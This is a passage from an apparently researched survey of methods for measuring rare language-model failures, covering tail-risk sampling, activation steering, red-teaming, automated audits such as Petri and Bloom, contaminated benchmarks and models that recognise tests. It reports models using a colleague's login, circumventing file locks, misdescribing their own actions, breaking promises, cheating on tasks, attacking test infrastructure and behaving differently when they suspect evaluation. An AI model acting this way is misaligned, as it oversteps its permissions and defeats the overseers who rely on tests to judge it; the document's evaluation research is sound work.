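Extrapolation across prompts needs a value of p for each one, and measuring p takes a lot of computation when harm can take many forms. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first measured it directly. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a publicly available safety test, and added no wording to get around the models' refusals. For each request, they collected one "greedy" response, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. They then sampled 10,000 responses to each with the usual random draw, and an automated judge decided which were harmful.

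| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

All five are open-weight models that had been through safety training. Llama-3.1-8B resisted more than 98% of requests when tested with one greedy response to each, but it gave a harmful response to almost three-quarters of the requests when given enough tries.

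Some of that increase may come from false alarms by the judge, as in Broadwater and Broadwater's retests. False alarms probably don't account for most of it, because Olmo gave just as many responses and the judge found harm in its responses to only 17.9% of requests.

The models' ranking also depended on the number of samples. With few responses per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but after 1,000 responses per request, Llama had done so for more requests. To see how this can happen, suppose one model fails half the time on 2 requests out of 100 and never on the rest, while another fails once in 1,000 tries on 70 of the 100. With one response per request, the first model fails about once and the second almost certainly not at all. After 10,000 responses per request, the first has failed on 2 requests and the second on 70.

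Which of these two models is safer depends on how people use them. A persistent attacker would prefer the second, which eventually fails on most requests. But if users send each request equally often and only once, the first model fails on 1% of messages and the second on 0.07%. The 74% for Llama likewise measures what someone can get by asking repeatedly, and is weak evidence of how often ordinary users will see harm. Anyone claiming parity in the output tail has to specify whether they mean resistance to repeated attempts or the failure rate in ordinary use, because a model could match frontier models on one and trail far behind on the other.

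### Sampling from a less safe version

Sampling 10,000 responses to each of 313 requests produces about 3 million responses per model. Angell and colleagues reduce this number with importance sampling, which Kim and colleagues used to find school mathematics problems on which models make mistakes. Angell and colleagues apply it to the model's responses to a single prompt. The tester deliberately makes a less safe version of the model, samples responses from it, and corrects the estimate for the difference between the two versions.

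The tester makes the less safe version by changing the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Subtracting the average activations on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones gives a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing that direction from the activations as the model runs makes it refuse less often. This method, called activation steering, requires no further training.

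The correction works by weighting. Each harmful response x counts for

(probability of x under the original model) / (probability of x under the less safe version)

and the estimate of p is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of samples. Suppose the original model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 tries and the less safe version once in ten. Among 500 samples from the less safe version, about 50 will be harmful. If each is 1,000 times less likely under the original, each counts for one-thousandth. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives one in 10,000, the right answer. Had the tester taken 500 samples from the original model, there would have been a 95% chance of seeing no harm at all.

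In practice, each response has its own weight, which can make the estimates unreliable. For example, the original model might sometimes give dangerous instructions as a story, which the less safe version almost never does because it answers the question directly. Most runs would then miss the stories and give too low an estimate, but occasionally a run would include one with an enormous weight and give far too high an estimate. To limit this, Angell and colleagues keep the less safe version fairly close to the original. They can blend the two models' probabilities at each token, or have the less safe version write only the opening of a response and the original write the rest. A program tries various settings and picks those that should give the most stable estimates.

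The resulting estimates mostly matched those from ordinary sampling, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 were enough to estimate a p of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, on two models and 20 leading questions for each behaviour, and it saved the most samples where the behaviour was rarest. But the comparison used 10,000 ordinary samples, so it can't confirm estimates much below one in 10,000. The paper's estimate for one request to Phi-4 is 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check by ordinary sampling.

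Because the estimates take little compute, Angell and colleagues could test how much they depend on wording. They had xAI's Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful response was about one in a million, but the highest estimate among the 25 rewordings was 19%. A value of p for one wording is therefore weak evidence about the situation the prompt describes. To compare two models on the email about the covered-up injury, a tester would need many versions of the email and many responses to each.

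Researchers can also use estimates like these to make forecasts across prompts, instead of the fixed sentences that Jones and colleagues mostly used. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. However, they split the requests at random, so different wordings of the same request could appear in both groups. The result therefore supports forecasts for new wordings more than for new kinds of request.

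Later sampling methods target rarer events. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) explains that steering needs examples of the failure to start from. Its method instead adjusts the model's parameters until the failure becomes common. The method estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion, though on models with at most about 2.6 billion parameters. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model. The program pauses partway through a batch of responses, drops some that seem unlikely to lead to a failure, and makes extra copies of those whose activations suggest that one may be coming.

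### Estimating over prompts

These samplers all hold the prompt fixed and look for rare responses. The reverse problem is to estimate how often a model that responds predictably will meet a prompt that makes it fail. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this problem in very small models, with one to four layers where a large model has dozens. They generated random prompts from simple recipes, such as a line of Spanish tokens, and counted a "failure" when the model's most probable next token was a particular one. The probability of failure was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured it by running each model on more than 4 billion prompts, then gave each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

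Importance sampling, which here meant searching for prompts that made the chosen token more likely, performed best. But it has to find at least one prompt that triggers the failure, which may be as hard as the search developers already do to find failures to train away. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried a method that doesn't require finding one. It splits the model's activations on each prompt into two parts and recombines parts from different prompts as though they were independent, which turns 65,000 real samples into 4 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of artificial activations that would produce the chosen token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that the recombined estimates tend to be too high for rare events, while the search methods often find nothing and return zero. In that comparison, the best method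 depended on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it.

Every method described so far was built for models whose internal workings or token probabilities the tester can read. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RareTrap, which needs only to send prompts and read the responses, so it can run on commercial models. The researchers tried it on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, looking for responses of at least 20,000 tokens, which waste money and computing time.

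RareTrap uses a small open-weight model to turn random numbers into prompts of about 40 tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to a high level of reasoning effort, it worked as follows:

1. It sent 1,000 random prompts. A tenth of the responses were longer than 878 tokens.
2. It made small changes to the random numbers behind those 100 prompts, keeping only changes that still gave responses above 878 tokens, until it had a new set of 1,000. A tenth of the new set passed 1,719 tokens.
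3. It repeated the process from there, and a tenth of the next set passed 8,118 tokens.
4. It repeated it once more, and about a third of the last set reached 20,000.

Multiplying the shares, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, gives a probability of about 1 in 3,000. The whole run took 3,700 prompts. The estimate for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort was 1.3%.

These numbers don't show that GPT-5.4 is about 40 times as likely to run on in ordinary use. The random prompts are strings of tokens that hardly anyone would type, and Eshra and colleagues warn against taking the results "as estimates of deployment prevalence". When they used a different small model to generate the prompts, the estimates for the open-weight models changed by up to two orders of magnitude. The two commercial models also ran at different effort settings. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts to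 Claude, so the estimate for Claude partly measures the filter rather than the model.

Like any use of near misses, the step-by-step search also needs a scale for how close a response comes to the failure. Length and repetition, the only two behaviours the paper tested, both have one. The intermediate steps are less clear for a model that decides to hide evidence of an injury. A judge could perhaps grade responses from harmless to seriously bad, but the search would work only if small changes to a prompt changed the grade by small amounts.

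### Who can run these methods

The group that post-trains an open-weight model has its parameters and can use any of these methods on it. The frontier model used for comparison is usually closed. Its developer keeps the parameters and activations private and gives outsiders few or no token probabilities, so they can't steer the model, retrain it, or measure p for a fixed sentence with little compute. Angell and colleagues hope that future versions of their sampler will work with less access, but even the version they sketch would need the model's output probabilities.

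An outsider can still sample a closed model repeatedly, which is all the forecast requires and is how Jones and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku for telltale words. But a prompt with a p of one in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of responses to measure well, all at the provider's prices, and a filter may block some of them. The group would probably end up with fine-grained estimates for its own model and only a rough upper bound for the frontier model. For example, if its own model fails on a prompt once in a million tries, and the frontier model produces no failures in 3,000 responses to the same prompt, the frontier model's failure rate could still be 1,000 times higher or 1,000 times lower.

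A frontier developer comparing two versions of its own model doesn't have this problem, and neither would an independent tester with full access. Most of the team that made the forecasts for Claude worked at Anthropic, so they could read the probability of a harmful sentence directly from the model.

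## Searching for failures by red-teaming and automated audits

Sampling and forecasting start from prompts that a tester already has. In red-teaming, people or other models search for inputs that make a model fail, and they can find situations as rare as the one with the farmer's bottle of sheep medicine.

A search usually begins with a bad behaviour to look for, such as an AI office assistant helping to hide an accident at work. The searcher writes scenarios in which a model might do this. In one, an assistant sorting email finds a message about a covered-up injury. The searcher runs each scenario over several turns, because the model may misbehave only after the manager asks it to delete the message. A person or another model then grades the transcripts. The searcher keeps the scenarios with the worst grades, writes variations on them and repeats the process.

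Testing variations on the worst cases finds failures quickly, but the results don't show how often failures occur. Suppose a model fails in 2 of the first 100 scenarios, and the searcher writes 50 variations on each of those two. If the model fails in 40 of the 100 new scenarios, the measured failure rate rises from 2% to 40% even though the model hasn't changed. Neither figure describes ordinary use, because nobody knows how often an assistant encounters such messages.

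One confirmed failure proves that a gap exists. If a developer claims that its model never helps to hide an accident, one genuine transcript of it doing so disproves the claim. To refute a claim that the model matches a frontier model, the tester also has to run the scenario several times on the frontier model, which may fail too.

### Redwood's injury filter

The safety research group Redwood Research used this kind of search to try to eliminate almost all failures. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used story-writing as a harmless stand-in for settings where a single failure could be catastrophic. One language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. A smaller model, the classifier, rejected the sentence if it seemed to describe an injury to a character. Any injury that the classifier let through counted as a catastrophe.

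The researchers first trained the classifier on about 166,000 passages that contractors had labelled. They then ran three rounds of adversarial training, finding inputs that the model got wrong and training it on them. In the first round, contractors wrote passages that fooled the classifier. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those passages. In the third, contractors revised passages with the help of purpose-built software. The three rounds supplied almost 19,000 training passages.

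Failures became harder to find. Contractors using the software needed an average of 13 minutes to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without the software, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. The ordinary failure rate did not change. In about 100,000 new passages, 2,447 of which contained an injury, each classifier missed two injuries.

The test was very unlikely to show an improvement, though. Redwood had made the classifier so strict that it also rejected about a quarter of the harmless passages, and even the original version missed fewer than one injury in 1,000. Redwood would have needed tens of thousands of injuries to detect whether that rate had halved. Ziegler and colleagues also timed the search for failures because they knew that very low failure rates are hard to measure.

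But the time it takes to find a failure depends on who is searching. The contractors mostly produced borderline cases. In the worst of ten passages that fooled the final classifier, a dead woman's father smiles at her in the afterlife, which only implies that he has died too. When the researchers used the same software with different ideas about where to look, they found passages that described injuries directly. Anyone relying on the contractors' results would have concluded that the worst failures were gone.

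The team had hoped to build a classifier it could not break, but later concluded that it had fallen well short. It also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to spot the style of the contractors' passages. If so, the extra minutes are weak evidence about other kinds of failure.

The rule of three also applies to search time, provided the chance of finding a failure stays the same from hour to hour. If a searcher works for T hours and finds nothing, the 95% upper bound on that searcher's rate of finding failures is about 3/T per hour. After 30 hours, the bound is one failure every ten hours. This bound applies only to that searcher using those methods, and someone else might find a failure within a few hours.

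A comparison of two models could copy how Redwood assigned its contractors. Each day the researchers randomly assigned each contractor to a classifier, without saying which one it was, so that contractors would put about the same effort into finding failures in each.

### How a Petri audit works

Ziegler and colleagues had also tried and failed to train a language model to do the contractors' job. Three years later, general-purpose models could do similar work from written instructions. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source program for automated audits. It has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools. When Anthropic announced the handover and Petri's third version, it said it had used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

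Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the manual for Petri's third version, calls the three models in an audit the auditor, the target (the model under test) and the judge. The audit begins with a seed, a short plain-English description of a situation to explore, such as flattery of a user in a manic episode. Petri comes with more than 170 seeds. The auditor uses the seed to invent a user, write the target's system prompt and start a conversation. If the target asks to open a file, the auditor makes up the contents, since no such file exists. If the target resists, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.

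The conversation lasts up to 30 turns. The judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, such as unprompted flattery or signs that the target suspects a test, and justifies each score by citing particular messages. Researchers can sort the transcripts by score and read the worst ones.

Anthropic's first audits are relevant to the email about the injury. The auditor gave the target a routine job in a fictional organisation, such as summarising documents, and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the files. Some models tried to disclose the wrongdoing on their own initiative. A few of these attempts were over harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets. The instructions made a large difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5's average score for this behaviour fell from about 0.25 in the original scenario to below 0.05 when the scenario no longer gave it freedom to act independently.

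### What the scores mean

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports a larger comparison, in which two auditor models took each target through 181 seeds and three judges scored every transcript. This gave 1,086 scores per target, but they cover only 181 situations. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) warns of a similar limit in its own Petri results. It reports 1,500 audits on each of several versions of GPT-4.1, but these covered only 15 kinds of failure, and scores for the same kind tended to be alike.

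Anthropic also warns that the scores are meaningful mainly in comparison with one another. The absolute values depend on how many seeds could plausibly bring out a behaviour, which is largely arbitrary. Adding 50 seeds about shutting a model down, for example, would worsen the average score of a model that resists shutdown, even though the model itself hadn't changed.

Comparisons between models can mislead too. Anthropic advises seed writers to try their drafts on a few models, sometimes including older ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet that misbehave more readily, and to drop seeds that seem unlikely to reveal much. A library built this way should be good at catching failures that known models have. But if an outside group's newly trained model had an unusual failure that no seed tests for, the model would still score well.

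A low score can also mean that the target did not notice the opportunity for misconduct. When Anthropic made its seeds more realistic, it moved these opportunities later in the conversation and surrounded them with mundane material. Several models then took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. In the transcripts, some appeared to have overlooked the opportunity.

The individual transcripts are firmer evidence than the average scores, which depend on the mix of seeds. In the January 2026 audits, xAI's Grok 4 repeatedly took actions nobody had asked for and then misdescribed them when questioned. Those transcripts are worrying whatever Grok's average score.

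### Counting one behaviour with Bloom

Once a search has turned up a behaviour, a developer will want to know how common it is. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a companion program to Petri that tries to measure this. The user describes one behaviour, and the program works in four stages:

1. A model studies the description and works out what would count as an example.
2. It writes a set of scenarios that might bring the behaviour out, often 50 or 100.
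3. It plays each scenario out with the target, simulating the user and any tools.
4. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears.

Unlike Petri, Bloom does not go back and try again, so each scenario runs to its end. Its main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7. This rate is an average over scenarios that a model invented to produce the behaviour, whereas an elicitation probability belongs to a single prompt. A rate of 20% therefore does not show how often the behaviour appears in real conversations.

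Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they had no true rate to check Bloom against. Instead, they secretly instructed models to show one of ten quirks, such as flattery, and tested whether Bloom could distinguish these models from ordinary ones. It could for every quirk except self-promotion, where the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the one instructed to.

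The measured rate also depends on the model that runs the test. One of the quirks was to grow more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Most of the models that Gupta and colleagues used as testers measured a difference of about 6 points between the quirky model and the ordinary one, but GPT-5 measured only 1. In a test of whether four Claude models favour themselves when judging, the ranking changed considerably with the tester's reasoning effort, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased. Meridian Labs therefore asks users of *Petri Bloom*, the version of Bloom that runs on Petri's framework, to cite results with the full configuration.

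### Continuing real sessions

An auditor that invents everything may invent situations that would never arise. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) had a judge compare Petri transcripts with real ones. The judge picked the audit as more realistic only 4.6% of the time. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised this to 32.8%, but did not significantly change how often models cheated on their tasks.

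Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, started with 100 public sessions in which people had used a coding agent. They cut each session partway through and had an auditor continue it for up to three exchanges. The auditor steered towards one of three situations: the agent's login fails while a colleague's login details sit in a nearby file, the file the agent needs to change is locked, or the user only asks questions and never requests a change. A judge found the continued sessions about as realistic as the originals, and clearly more realistic than audits that Petri had built from scratch.

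Lim and Neo ran all 300 combinations on each of three models. They scored how far each model exceeded its instructions on a 10-point scale, and the averages were close, at 1.53 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, 1.50 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1.38 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. But each model was the worst in a different situation. DeepSeek used the colleague's login most often, GPT-5.6 Terra got round the lock most often, and Kimi treated a question as an instruction most often. When Lim and Neo added a written rule against getting round the lock, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Terra stopped entirely, but Kimi did not.

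The three models looked roughly equal on average, but the rates for particular behaviours ranged from 1% to 94% and depended far more on the situation than on the model. Real sessions make an audit more believable, but Lim and Neo chose the three situations, and the results don't show how often a coding agent encounters any of them.

### How far to trust the judge

All these tools depend on a model that grades transcripts. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores (1 means identical rankings), and the next best model had 0.75. Opus agreed with people most consistently on very high and very low scores. But the sample was small, and the team had refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of the top two models.

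Other behavioural tests have checked their judges on more answers. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests AI systems for undesirable behaviour. Its judge agreed with human raters on 86.7% of labels, and the raters agreed with one another on 88.9%, so replacing the judge with a person would have made little difference.

*SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models follow the norms of honest research, had three people label 1,000 responses. The judges agreed least with the people, and the people agreed least with each other, when the improper request was covert. This is a problem for finding rare failures, because common and blatant failures would probably have been found already, and those that remain may be harder to judge.

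The judge's errors affect the two tools differently. In a search, a person can read the flagged transcripts and discard false alarms, so the main problem is the failures the judge misses. Both kinds of error affect Bloom's elicitation rate, and nobody reads every transcript to correct them.

### When nobody has settled the right answer

Some graders may disagree even when they are careful, because the right behaviour is unspecified. Developers describe how they want their models to behave in model specifications, which contain principles such as assuming that users mean well. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) searched for situations in which such principles conflict.

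The researchers started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write a request for each pair that made it hard to honour both values. They also had the models write two more versions of each request, one with the user leaning towards each value. After removing failed attempts, they had more than 410,000 requests, including a varied subset of about 300,000.

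Zhang and colleagues put the requests to twelve frontier models, five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI and one each from Google and xAI. When asked whether an internet company should charge poor rural communities less than wealthy cities, Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for the lower price, while GPT-4.1 emphasised the need for profit. For each of the two values in a request, Claude Opus 4 wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing the value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and then scored each model's answer. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement on a request as the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using whichever value gave the larger figure. They counted 1.5 or more as high, which is the result when half the models score 6 and half score 3.

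At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000. The program was designed to produce hard requests, so these figures don't measure how often models disagree in ordinary use. The values came from Claude's conversations and Claude models did most of the scoring, which may have affected the results. Still, the disagreements show that frontier models don't share a single standard of behaviour that another model could match.

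The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification, with three judge models voting on each answer. All five models broke the specification or left the judges unsure on 9.7% of the requests where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. When five quite different answers all fail, the specification itself may be at fault. For example, for some requests with both dangerous and legitimate uses, answering would break a safety principle and refusing would break the principle of assuming good intentions.

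The judge models often interpreted the same rules differently, and each pair agreed on only about 70% of answers. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model being tested supplied one. OpenAI's o3 judged the curriculum acceptable because it contained nothing false, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged it inaccurate because it left out two well-established theories. The specification did not say which reading was correct, so a better judge would not settle the dispute.

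In other cases, answers of very different quality met the specification. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every OpenAI model declined to explain how to make a gun. Some also suggested safer forms of protection and others only refused, but all of them passed. An outside group could therefore match OpenAI's models on this measure with a model that is much less useful to such a user.

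In the case of the covered-up injury, one model might only tell the user about the message, while another also contacts a regulator. Anthropic thinks current AI systems generally should not report to outsiders on their own initiative, partly because they often see only part of the situation and misunderstand it. A developer who disagrees could instead count the first model's decision not to contact the regulator as the failure.

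## Held-out tests and models that notice they are being tested

When a red-team search finds a failure, the developer usually trains the model not to repeat it. Suppose a model helped a manager delete an email about a covered-up injury, and the developer added that scenario to the training examples. The model will probably pass the same scenario next time, but that is weak evidence about how it would handle a request to delete a voice message about a faulty lift. To find out, the developer needs a held-out test, meaning one it hasn't used to train the model or to choose between training methods.

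### How a test loses its value

A test score is evidence about how a model behaves in other situations only if the developer's work has not favoured the tested ones. Developers can easily break this condition by accident.

The most obvious way for a test to stop being held out is for the model to train on its items. Pre-training draws on much of the public web, so the training data can include published tests and their answers. A model that searches the web can also find the answers while taking the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to BrowseComp, which tests how well models find obscure information online, had leaked through academic papers, blog posts and code-sharing sites. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers.

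OpenAI suspected that earlier exposure had inflated GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on known software flaws. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw that the task described, so it recalled a different one and exploited that instead.

A developer can also spoil a held-out test by training on data that resembles its items. Suppose a test has 50 scenarios in which an office assistant finds an incriminating document among routine files. Someone who has seen the test asks a language model to write 5,000 training scenarios about office assistants and incriminating documents. None of them copies a test item, so a search for duplicates would find nothing. Training on them will probably raise the score, even if the model learns only what to do with incriminating documents in offices. In that case, the higher score would support a claim about that situation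 but not about wrongdoing in general.

Even without such training data, a developer can make a test less reliable by using it repeatedly to choose between methods. Suppose it tries 20 training methods, each producing a model that fails in 10% of the relevant situations, and runs each model on 200 held-out scenarios. The models fail about 20 times on average, but the counts vary by chance, and the best of the 20 will typically fail only about 12 times. The developer picks that model and reports a failure rate of 6%. On 200 new scenarios, the same model would fail about 20 times, or 10%.

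Selection undermines the rule of three as well. If all 20 models have a true failure rate of 2%, each has less than a 2% chance of getting through 200 scenarios without a failure, but there is a 30% chance that at least one of them will. If one does, the developer would calculate an upper bound of 1.5%, which is below the true rate.

A larger test reduces the error. With 20,000 scenarios, the best of the 20 models in the first example would appear to fail about 9.6% of the time. But few groups could write that many different scenarios about one rare situation. Researchers also select among models when they read the failed transcripts, adjust the training and rerun the test, and they may do this dozens of times without keeping count.

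### Building a test for rare behaviour

A useful held-out test comes from a different source than the training data and uses a different format. If a language model wrote the training scenarios as office emails, the test could use phone transcripts and coding sessions that people adapted from real cases. If both sets came from the same source, the tested model might do well by picking up that source's writing habits. Redwood Research suspected that its injury classifier did well partly because it had picked up the contractors' style.

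The test should also present the same underlying choice in several independent ways, because rewording one scenario, even 100 times, would not show whether the model behaves well in different settings. A test of whether a model helps to conceal harm could include one set of scenarios about sorting email, another about a user asking for advice about a neighbour, and another about a program whose log records a safety fault. If a model does well on the email scenarios and badly on the log scenarios, it has probably learned something specific to email rather than learned to avoid concealing harm in general.

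The developer will still want to check progress during training, so it needs at least two held-out sets. It can use the first as often as it likes to choose between methods. It runs the second once, on the chosen model, and reports the result whatever it is. If the model does badly and the developer goes back to improve it, the second set has become a development test, and the developer needs a new final test. An experiment with automated researchers used three tiers of tests.

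New failures are a good source of new test items. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then built a test based on the incident. The model gets a very hard hacking task and could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also made a version of ExploitBench that contains only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Such items are fresh for one generation of models at most, since the next may train on reports of the incident.

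Like red-teaming, a test built from such items doesn't show how often the rare situation comes up in use.

### Private items and outside checks

Keeping test items private protects them from leaking into training data, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the scenarios are plausible, whether the grading is fair, or whether the developer dropped the items its model failed. This is a serious problem for rare situations, because readers can't interpret the score without knowing, for instance, whether the developer counts reporting to a regulator as a failure.

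Publishing the items lets others criticize all of this, but the items then start to leak. Encrypting the answers partly prevents this, but Claude Opus 4.6 got around the encryption. A developer could publish some of the items and keep the rest private, or publish each test after retiring it. It could also let an independent institute inspect the private items and run the final test. To show that it has not changed the items, the developer can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file beforehand, and anyone can check the file against it once the file is public.

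An outside group has a harder time keeping test items private, because comparing its model with a closed frontier model requires sending the items to the frontier developer's servers. Unless the developer agrees not to train on them, the test may be usable for only one comparison.

### How often models recognise a test

A private test with new scenarios can still give misleading results if the model recognises that it is being tested, because it may then give the answers it predicts the testers expect. In December 2026, OpenAI said its newer models can often recognise tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a summary of a report in the technology publication The Decoder. OpenAI therefore also monitors its models during training and internal use, and uses auditing agents to look for misbehaviour.

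The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model writes that it may be taking a test. Anthropic reports that this rate rose from 20% to 80% during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

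The count can also change for unrelated reasons. Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more comments about being tested than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and changes in how they were phrased, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of its findings.

Another method is to ask the model. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. It asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether its purpose was to complete a task or to measure performance. The transcript's score was the share of answers that indicated a test.

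The results are AUROC scores. AUROC is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored higher than the company's older ones.

Li and colleagues also had to guard against selection effects, because they picked the best set of up to five questions for each model from a list of 20, which allows 21,699 combinations. They chose each set using a fifth of the transcripts, and in a check on four models, the chosen questions also worked well on transcripts outside that fifth.

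The results still depend on where the real conversations came from. In a separate comparison of six models, transcripts produced by Claude Opus 4.5 looked the most like real use to every model, and which model produced a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores. A model could therefore rank as more aware because of which model's conversations the researchers used.

Asking a model directly whether it is being tested also gives it a hint. Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they did not test.

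*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results on whether Claude Mythos 5.2 internally recognizes that it is being tested. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed each automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped one of its choices. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

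These percentages come from audits, many of them in strange situations, and would probably differ for other tests. Measures of a model's awareness of being tested can also contradict each other. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on the model's release, points out that the model's own statements suggested more awareness than in its recent predecessors, but results from Petri suggested less. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

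Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, could also tell when they were being evaluated (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). According to Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to near the American level within a few months. An outside group that post-trains an open-weight model may therefore start with one that already recognises tests.

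Post-training can make models more likely to notice that they are being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found in a joint study that during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, models reasoned more about whether they were being tested. A developer may therefore increase this awareness without training for it, making its alignment tests harder to interpret.

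### What recognition does to behaviour

Some experiments fit the worry that models behave better when they suspect a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes one in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning. Covert misbehaviour increased when they removed passages about being tested and decreased when they inserted such passages from other transcripts.

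A more direct test is to tell the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 and Fable 5.1 a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one line and one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Fable 5.2 also still cheated on a flawed programming task that nobody had designed as a trap.

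But awareness of being tested can also make models behave worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's agent tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose and telling it a false one shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

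Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other* reports that Google DeepMind researchers found Gemini took more unethical actions when it interpreted an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a hacking challenge. In one case, it reasoned that the solution was to blackmail someone.

*当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, describes a more systematic test by Apollo Research and OpenAI of how a model's beliefs about its grader affect its behavior. The researchers trained two copies of a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 on made-up documents. One set of documents claimed that the company's leaders valued honesty but that the automated grader rewarded finishing the task. The other set claimed the reverse. Each copy then promised a supervisor not to edit a file that it had to edit to finish the task. The first copy broke its promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. The researchers put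 the beliefs in training documents because a model that read them in its instructions might have suspected a test.

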